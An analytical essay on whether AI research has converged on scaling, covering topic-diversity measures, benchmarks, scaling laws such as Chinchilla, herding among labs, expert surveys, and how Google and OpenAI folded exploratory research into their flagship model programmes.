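A count of topics can miss convergence on a single method. If every vision researcher and every language researcher adopts the transformer, each topic's share of papers stays the same. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) described two waves of this unification. Deep learning pushed other methods to the margins from about 2015, and transformers then replaced the different kinds of neural network that vision and language researchers had been using. Vision researchers could now easily read papers about language, which helps good ideas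 spread, but a weakness in the transformer would affect both fields.

### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. A larger collection usually contains more rare topics, so the researchers compared repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They focused on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs, and covered health, ethics and methods outside deep learning less.

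Much of this is to be expected from companies that sell advertising and online services. It also doesn't show that the companies resemble one another. Suppose one lab works only on vision and another only on symbolic AI, and the distance between the two topics is 0.9. Each lab has a Rao-Stirling index of zero, but their combined index is 0.225 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9). If both labs then split their work evenly between the two topics, each lab's index rises to 0.225, so each looks more diverse even though both now have the same mix of topics. The combined index stays the same.

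The analysis of individual organisations is less convincing than the comparison of samples. It covers 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, from 2018 to 2020, and gives 18 estimates of how being a company relates to diversity. Fifteen are negative, and all 18 carry at least one star for statistical significance. But 13 of the 18 have t-values (the estimate divided by its standard error) between −2 and 2, and researchers usually want a t-value to be at least about 2 in size. One is −0.15, which is indistinguishable from noise.

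Nine of the estimates have a further problem, because they also adjust for each organisation's typical level of diversity. Whether an organisation is a company doesn't change from year to year, so that adjustment should leave no variation from which to estimate the effect of being a company. Only two of the other nine estimates have t-values beyond 2.

MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the organisations with the narrowest research. The ranking adjusts for how much each one publishes, so MIT covered a narrower range of research than you would expect from its output, but not necessarily a narrower range than a small college. Klinger and colleagues advised caution because most of the confidence intervals were very wide. If the ranking is right, a lab that recruits from these universities will get people who have already specialised in similar things.

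Companies also work closely with elite universities. About 60% of company papers had a university co-author, and the top American universities were the most frequent partners. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjusting for topic and year. Companies could therefore have influenced the field far more than their 10% share of research participation suggests. Citations can't show whether they did, because a researcher may cite a company's paper without changing what she works on.

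### How benchmarks favoured scale

Koch and Peterson blame the convergence on benchmarking. A benchmark combines a task with a set of test data and a score, usually a single number (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In image recognition, for example, the score might be the percentage of pictures a program labels correctly. Anyone can then rank programs without understanding how they work.

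Benchmarking began as a way for DARPA, a government agency, to check what its funding was producing. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed a competition for speech-recognition systems. The team whose system transcribed an unseen recording most accurately would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a symbolic system from Carnegie Mellon. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the statistical approach won decisively the following year against a larger field. At first, then, benchmarking helped an unfashionable method because the test didn't depend on anyone's reputation.

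For the next 25 years, several methods did well on benchmarks, including decision trees, Bayesian models and support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible boundary. None could do much better than the others while data and computing power were scarce. Researchers also used other measures, such as the learning curve, a popular graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data.

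Suppose method A gets 80% right after 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while method B gets 50% and then 95%. A leaderboard based on the larger dataset would rank B first but omit A's advantage with less data, which a learning curve would show.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, closely resembled a network design from 1989. But it had about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and graphics chips made it practical to train. Other methods couldn't exploit large datasets and these chips as well. After AlexNet, the safest way to get a paper accepted was to start from the current best network and improve its score slightly, often by making it bigger. Companies had similar reasons to prefer scaling. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from more data and computation might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed".

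Koch and Peterson based their account on 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for five approaches and estimated how many appeared on each. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level. Deep learning therefore drove out its competitors only in relative terms, as their share of a growing field shrank.

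Benchmarks can't fully explain the narrowing, since AI researchers used them for a quarter of a century while still pursuing a variety of methods. Benchmarks seem to narrow a field when more money keeps improving one method but not its rivals. No comparable field has had big datasets and fast chips without benchmarks, so nobody can say how far AI would have converged without them.

Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture was extraordinarily productive. They think it brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than decades of freer exploration had. They also think the question of whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than basic science cannot be answered.

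Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, also accept that benchmarking was not a mistake. They object that an idea with no immediate benefit cannot survive when everybody uses the same test. In the late 1990s, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, so researchers reasonably moved to them, but those results turned out to be misleading. New methods are also at a disadvantage because established ones have years of tuned settings, software and training recipes behind them, and a new method has to recreate much of that before a comparison is fair.

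Fair comparisons are expensive, which also favours big organisations. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that reviewers treat large models and complicated experiments as signs of depth. A researcher who uses a small network to isolate a mechanism may then lose out to one who raises a leading benchmark score by half a point. Both papers are opinion papers, so they explain how benchmarks could exclude ideas but don't measure how many ideas have been excluded.

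Benchmarks pose a further difficulty for safety research, because people have to agree on what would count as an aligned model before they can score one. A translation test, by contrast, can compare a program's output with good human translations. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Where they do, a lab can improve its safety score just by building a more capable model, and a leaderboard would give it little reason to try anything else.

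### What happened to researchers who didn't switch

In Kitcher's model, an approach becomes less rewarding as more researchers join it, because they share the credit. The opposite seems to have happened during the deep learning boom. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year to 2022, it scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

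After 2013, a researcher whose similarity score was ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations than others from the same conference and year. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so a researcher who looked only at the first few years would have seen little reason to change direction.

The most productive researchers changed direction least, perhaps because they had the most output to lose. Meanwhile, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily more like those at ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013.

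Papers on shrinking topics have fewer potential readers, but Bao and colleagues found that this explained only about a fifth of the citation penalty. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records from before 2013, however, the persistent ones were only about one percentile point behind in citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra output remained, at about 0.84 papers a year, so the productivity result is more secure than the citation penalty.

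The similarity score also doesn't distinguish between old methods and new ones. Someone who worked on neural networks in both 2008 and 2018 would count as persistent, just like a colleague who stayed with support vector machines. The results suggest that researchers gained attention by changing what they worked on, which would help a field converge quickly on a new method, but they don't show that those who didn't change were wrong about the science.

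### After large language models

More recent counts show another sharp concentration, this time within deep learning. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025 and finds that their ranking changed abruptly after 2022 at all five. At one language-processing venue, papers on large language models rose from very few to about 445 in 2025. Neural machine translation, previously the leading topic there, peaked around 2019 and then levelled off.

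*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds a similar pattern in more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Research on translation networks and on graph neural networks, which learn from connected data such as molecules, was flat or declining. Both are forms of deep learning, so the methods no longer growing are often ones that had displaced older methods. Some of the decline may just reflect general models handling tasks that used to need their own research programmes.

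New topics have also multiplied inside the dominant approach, such as models that look up documents before answering and models that handle images as well as text. Whether this counts as diversity depends on where you draw the boundaries between topics. Without some measure of the distance between them, a growing list of subtopics can make a concentrating field look varied. Suppose 60% of a conference's papers are about language models and four other topics have 10% each. The chance that two random papers are on different topics is 60%. Dividing the language-model papers into six equal subtopics raises that chance to 90% for the same papers. The Rao-Stirling index, which accounts for distance, rises only from 0.270 to 0.285 if the subtopics are 0.1 apart and all other pairs of topics are 0.9 apart.

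Two broader studies give mixed support for narrowing. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI into 150 topics and finds that their shares became more equal until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. Klinger and colleagues' measure of balance rose strongly just after 2012, so the two studies differ on when concentration began. They used different sets of topics, and neither result is clearly more reliable.

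*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the wording of papers before and after 2022. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but computer science seemed to be converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Diversity also appeared to drop in the health and life sciences, though much of that drop disappeared once the analysis excluded 105 stock phrases. AI researchers also use language models to help them write, so similar wording in their papers could easily reflect a common prose style rather than a common research agenda.

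### Research that labs don't publish

All these studies count papers, and labs decide which of their results become papers. Koch and Peterson noted that OpenAI submitted its reports for formal publication only occasionally, so a database of conference papers will miss many. DeepMind reportedly embargoes sensitive papers for six months, so those would appear late. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to withhold mostly applied findings. That may have been reasonable in 2020, but a lab today has more reason to hide how it trains its main model than to hide a side project.

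This can make a lab look more varied than it is. Suppose 90 of its 100 researchers work on the main model and publish two papers a year between them, while the other ten pursue unrelated ideas and publish ten. More than 80% of the lab's papers are about something other than the main model, although 90% of its researchers work on that model. If the lab stops publishing on the main model, its public research looks even more varied, although its researchers are still doing the same work.

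Secrecy can hide variety as well. A lab that thinks it has found a better design than the transformer has a strong reason not to publish it before building a product. Publication counts also miss the failed alternatives that labs keep to themselves, though each was a real departure from the common approach. The counts could therefore understate or overstate the variety of research, and the bias may differ between labs.

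The best comparison of company and university research ends in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and most of its companies, such as IBM, Bosch and Siemens, were never frontier labs. Interviews can partly make up for this. Several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that the influence of large companies had made the field rigid about scaling. But interviewees can describe only the projects they know about. A lab's record of how it divides its staff and computing power among projects would be much better evidence, because it would include failed and secret projects and count each project in proportion to its size.

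## Whether the agreement on scaling is justified or a result of herding

When AI researchers say that scaling works, they may mean any of three things. The most modest is that larger models, more data and more computing power still make AI better. A bolder claim is that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some also mean that scaling deserves nearly all of the field's money, staff and chips. Scaling could keep improving AI without ever producing AGI on its own, and the field could still need other kinds of research, yet people often treat evidence for the modest claim as support for the other two.

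Agreement is more likely to be justified if rival groups have repeated the result, somebody predicted it before the experiment, and people who dislike the approach still accept it. It also matters whether labs adopted the view because of the evidence or because their competitors had. One sign of herding is that labs make the same choices about details they haven't tested. AI labs did this with scaling in 2020 and 2021, although the main idea was sound.

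### What the scaling laws predict

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a loss of 2.0, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 13.5%.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI on transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or computing power increased, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape mattered far less. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving, but said the trend would have to flatten eventually.

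At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly that added loss shrinks as N and D grow.

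*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the estimates to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, these give a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little data. Doubling the data would have reduced the loss by 0.030, and doubling the parameters by only 0.011. Either would have needed about twice the computation.

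Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much data, would make better use of the same computing budget. They then built that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes a hundred times the computation, lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.088, to 1.886. Repeating the increase lowers it by only 0.039, to 1.848.

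No term in the formula represents human-level ability. You can't tell from a loss of 1.848 whether a model could run a laboratory. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) recalls making this objection in 2022, arguing that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding. He also pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, unlike the law of gravity.

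### A minority bet that rivals followed

Other researchers had seen the pattern before OpenAI's study. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, measured how error fell with more data and larger models across many applications. Its results followed power laws, the same kind of curve as in the formula, but it noted that researchers hadn't yet concluded that such curves should hold across most of deep learning. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) looked for a way to predict error from model size and data together. These teams weren't completely separate from OpenAI's, since Amodei, who gave guidance on Kaplan's study, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu.

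Few labs acted on these findings at first. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, DeepMind's most prominent early research used reinforcement learning, and both DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI group, rushed to catch up after OpenAI succeeded with transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's study. If the curve had flattened at 10 billion parameters, OpenAI would have wasted a very expensive training run. The forecast was published four months before GPT-3, so it was a risky prediction that turned out well.

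Four of the ten people who wrote the OpenAI study, including Kaplan and Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic therefore started with a belief in scaling and had no need to copy it from a rival. DeepMind came to it later. Its paper *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a field focused on adding parameters and says that DeepMind "also pursued this line of research" with Gopher.

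DeepMind had good reason to train a large model by then, because GPT-3's results were public. But the labs also copied a detail that turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that with ten times as much computation, a lab should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. The table lists the models that followed, as given by Hoffmann and colleagues, and adds each model's developer and ratio of tokens to parameters.

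| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
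| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Three developers trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, and no model before Chinchilla came close to its ratio of tokens to parameters. This looks like herding. If one of the labs had tried ten tokens per parameter, it might have found in 2021 that they were using too few tokens for the size of their models.

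*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the old, mistaken advice took between 1.75 and 4 times as much computation as Chinchilla's recipe to reach the same loss. The estimate is highest, at about four times, for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model.

Part of the error came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a model checked partway through still had a high learning rate and looked worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run. They also trained larger models, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters.

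Chinchilla's recipe has held up better than some of the statistics behind it. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, reconstructed 240 data points from a graph and found that one of DeepMind's three methods had given poor estimates. The method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20, and its reported margin of error was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead researchers explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

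*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and also found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. That confirms the analysis but adds no new experimental evidence. Separate experiments by Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite, also found roughly equal growth, although DeepSeek found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

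The labs corrected their mistake in about two years because DeepMind trained a model whose performance contradicted the advice and published the result. Labs publish less now, so a similar mistake could last longer.

### From larger models to longer reasoning

Around 2024, labs also began to scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. They also began to scale computation at the time of use, which lets a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

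OpenAI published charts of both effects for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition exam, roughly a hundred times more computation at the time of use raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take several thousand times more of it. OpenAI left the amounts of computation off the charts, so outsiders can estimate only the multiples. Rival labs have since built reasoning models, which is a form of replication, but they haven't published enough for researchers to compare training curves, as was possible with Chinchilla's.

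A lab pays to train a model once but pays for long reasoning every time someone asks a question, so the model that is cheapest to train may not be the cheapest to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Labs often train a smaller model on far more data because it costs less to run.

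People disagree about whether these newer methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, count as scaling. Marcus saw them as evidence that the original kind of scaling had reached its limit. He cited what he took to be OpenAI's implicit admission, in February 2025, that it wouldn't reach GPT-5 just by building bigger clusters and gathering more training data. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said two months earlier that scaling laws weren't physical laws and that some scepticism was healthy. Supporters can reply that the newer methods also improve with more computation. But if every method that benefits from computation counts as scaling, the claim that scaling alone will reach AGI becomes almost impossible to disprove. If scaling means what it did in 2020, mainly training larger models to predict text, it was not enough on its own to produce today's models.

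### How much of the recent progress is scale

Progress in 2026 has been fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the best AI score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September on the test's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Marcus had argued in 2025 that longer reasoning would mostly help in mathematics and coding, where labs can generate plenty of verified data. The test covers neither, so the result is some evidence against his argument.

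The ARC Prize Foundation also scored the same model at 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The extra 37 points came from the surrounding software, not from a larger model or further training. The change from 0.50% to 62.7% is harder to explain, because the scores come from different models and their developers haven't published how much of the difference came from size, training data or new techniques.

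Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models arrived that year, which suggests that a change of method contributed, but labs were also increasing their spending. A steady annual rise is compatible with diminishing returns, since labs use much more computing power each year to achieve it.

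Researchers can compare a new method with an increase in scale by measuring how much computation the method saves. If Chinchilla's recipe reaches the same loss with a quarter of the computation, it is equivalent to using four times as much. To make this comparison for current models, a lab would have to train some with the old method at today's scale and others with the new method at an earlier scale. Even then, the two effects would be hard to separate completely, because reinforcement learning on difficult problems works only if the model already solves some of them, and a smaller model might not. Recent gains probably came from both scale and new methods, in unknown proportions.

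### What the sceptics dispute

Most prominent sceptics accept that scaling helps. Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun argued that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Sutskever, once one of scaling's best-known supporters, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Marcus concedes that scaling may be part of the solution. Transformer reports that most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep improving models in the near future.

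Some of these sceptics now run companies that depend on scaling being insufficient, and the labs' executives have a financial interest in the opposite view. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Because his company earns money from scaled models, this concession is more informative than the same estimate from a competitor. It is still a personal judgement, and he hasn't published a calculation behind it.

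Surveys are often the main evidence that experts reject scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result to language models, but the question covered "current AI approaches" in general.

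The 76% is also a weaker finding than it sounds. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% describes only the people interested enough to answer them. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, so many of them favoured an approach the leading labs mostly don't use. They may be right, but their views don't represent those of the labs. The survey also came out in March 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3.

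An older survey is more informative about herding because it asked people to guess what their colleagues thought. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They were about 5% of those eligible. The survey asked whether scaled-up versions of established techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% of respondents did, the largest such gap in the survey. More than 72% thought the field focused too much on scaling.

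A junior researcher who believed the 47% figure might have avoided working on an alternative to scaling because she expected reviewers to dislike it, even though most of them shared her doubts about scaling. If many people did this, scaling could have attracted more researchers than its actual support justified. The 47% figure is imprecise because respondents guessed in ranges 20 points wide, and Michael and colleagues used each range's midpoint to calculate the average. But this method can't explain an average as high as 47%, because it would have produced 10% if everyone had correctly chosen 0–20%. A larger limitation is that 73% of respondents were academics and only 22% worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about whether lab employees misjudged one another.

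Half of the respondents to the 2022 survey thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and the leading language models have since done very well without such representations. Some problem may still require them, but the survey result shows that widespread doubt about scaling among experts is no better a guide than widespread confidence if neither comes with a successful prediction.

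Marcus goes further and calls the agreement groupthink. After he wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, Altman, Musk, LeCun and others ridiculed him in public. Such treatment could discourage a lab employee from voicing similar doubts, but it isn't evidence that anyone kept quiet, as Janis's theory requires. Although LeCun mocked Marcus's article, he went on criticising the labs' reliance on language models. Marcus is more persuasive when he observes that American and Chinese companies are following nearly the same recipe, though they might do so because it works.

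Defenders of scaling have a good argument that AGI could be near even if it needs a new idea. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* starts from the rule of thumb that something which has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting nine more, and so a 25% chance of ending within three. Since the transformer is nine years old, there would be a 25% chance of an equally important advance in the next three years, and labs could quickly give it enormous computing power. But the rule forecasts poorly when you know something about the particular case, such as how many people are looking for the next advance.

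According to the post, labs will probably stick with language models while scaling keeps working, then try ideas they "already have lying around" if it stops. But somebody has to develop those ideas while they look unpromising. Neural networks took decades to become competitive, and a few papers on an alternative may be a long way from a method that a lab can scale. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that scaled-up models might invent the missing method, but he doesn't expect this soon. Others think automated researchers could arrive within a year or two, in which case neglecting alternatives now would matter much less.

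### A verdict on each claim

The agreement that scaling still improves models is justified. OpenAI predicted this improvement before GPT-3, several groups found similar curves, and most sceptics concede it. Competing companies also have good reason to reveal that a rival's expensive method doesn't work. The evidence is strongest for training larger models on more text and weaker for reinforcement learning, where labs publish less. Following GPT-3 was a reasonable response to a public result, although some of the copying was careless.

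Nobody has shown that scaling alone will reach AGI. Scaling laws predict loss, and extending them to human-level work requires an assumption that the laws themselves don't support. Progress since 2020 has combined scale with new ways of training and using models, and even Hassabis gives about even odds that a big idea is missing. But predictions that scaling would soon hit a wall also have a poor record. The evidence falls well short of justifying confidence in either direction.

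The case for giving scaling nearly all the resources is the weakest, at least for the field as a whole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling seemed misplaced without a comparable effort to understand it. The scaling formula also supports moving some money elsewhere. If Chinchilla's developers had used 10% less computation and kept the same ratio of data to parameters, the model's predicted loss would have risen from 1.974 to 1.977. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) argues more generally that scale remains productive but isn't a sufficient guide to spending by itself.

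A lab could object that rivals compete over small differences, and that a tenth of one company's budget might be too little to make an alternative work. It might also worry about safety. Marblestone argues that language models may be easier to align than systems that learn entirely from their own experience, because they pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. These are reasons to choose alternatives carefully and fund a few of them properly, but they don't justify every lab making the same choice.

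The publication Transformer reports that even the companies scaling hardest are looking for alternatives behind the scenes, but the companies don't disclose how much computing power those projects get. Herding probably explains more of the labs' similar spending than of their shared belief that scaling works. A lab can doubt that scaling is enough and still fear falling behind if it spends less on it than its rivals.

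## How exploratory research groups were merged into flagship model programmes

A lab that fears falling behind can move people and computing power from exploratory research to its flagship, the main model behind its products. Google, OpenAI and Meta have all moved in this direction since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Google's executives announced most of their changes publicly. The claim that OpenAI left other research short of computing power comes mainly from anonymous employees, and the company denies it.

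### How a flagship absorbs other work

The mergers start when a model becomes important to the company's income. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026), republished from the Financial Times, reports that ChatGPT had 800 million users by early 2026 and that OpenAI needed enough revenue to justify its $500 billion valuation. Improving such a model can bring in money within months, while an unrelated idea may take years to earn anything.

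Managers then give the flagship programme more computing power. At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits". An executive can guess what a better ChatGPT would earn, but has little basis for valuing a new kind of model. Applicants therefore have a strong incentive to explain how their work would help ChatGPT, even if the work has a different main purpose.

Giving a team too few chips can do more harm than giving it none. Suppose a new training method outperforms the standard one only with at least 1,000 chips, and the team gets 200. Its experiment will make the new method look worse, and executives will have a reason to turn down the next request. Several people close to OpenAI said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got no computing credits, or too few to validate their ideas.

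Competition also gives companies a reason to restrict publication. Google's researchers published the transformer when the company encouraged them to share their discoveries (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). DeepMind's reported embargo on sensitive papers now makes rivals wait longer to use them. But exploratory researchers have no successful product to point to, so they may need published results to convince anyone that their approach works.

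Some researchers from the merged groups then leave. If five of the ten people who would propose alternatives to the flagship programme resign, executives receive about half as many proposals and may conclude that hardly anyone wants to try something else. That makes it easier to favour the flagship again in the next round.

A rival's success can lead a company to concentrate on its flagship model, and Google and OpenAI have each given the other a reason to do so. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and merged its two AI labs the following year. In late 2025 the merged lab's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared its own code red, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

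### Google's two labs become one

Google had two AI labs for nine years. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis ran from London. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports that the two labs did research separately until ChatGPT caught Google off guard. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them in 2023 as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge and Dean as chief scientist. Pichai said combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

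Google then tied the merged lab more closely to its products. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of Google's chief AI architect. Albergotti reports that Kavukcuoglu was to bring models into products with "faster iteration, and greater efficiency", and would move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

On 5 August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of DeepMind. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and said he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI approached. In the memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu therefore decides how much exploratory research DeepMind does and is also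 responsible for its flagship model and that model's main product.

Dean left Google the same day to found a company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new after 27 years. Dean and Vinyals had helped lead Gemini's development, so not all four founders were exploratory researchers whom Gemini had pushed aside.

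Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them said that when something at Google is doing badly, the usual response is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Outsiders can see the new reporting lines but can't easily check how much autonomy researchers have within them.

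### What happened to AlphaFold

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The title of Moon's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) overstates the change, because AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still available. DeepMind said that many of the researchers had moved more than a year earlier.

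According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, some former members of the AlphaFold team now work on Gemini-based projects. Others work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or have joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who wrote the original AlphaFold papers have left the company.

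DeepMind had a good reason to end the project, which had largely met its goal, because closing finished projects frees researchers to start new ones. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test of protein prediction that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the decision was "not surprising", though researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work. Outside groups have also reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold.

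The change in strategy matters more than the end of one team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said that the lab had focused for nine years on grand challenges with concrete goals, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields. AlphaFold's developers could design a network specifically for proteins, whereas a team that builds on Gemini starts with a language model, and the resulting system has that model's weaknesses.

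John Jumper's case is the closest example of this process. Earlier in 2026 he and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined "Code Strike", a Google team set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Both then left for Anthropic, though not necessarily because they missed protein research. DeepMind employees told Nolan that departures also reflected aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in labs about to go public.

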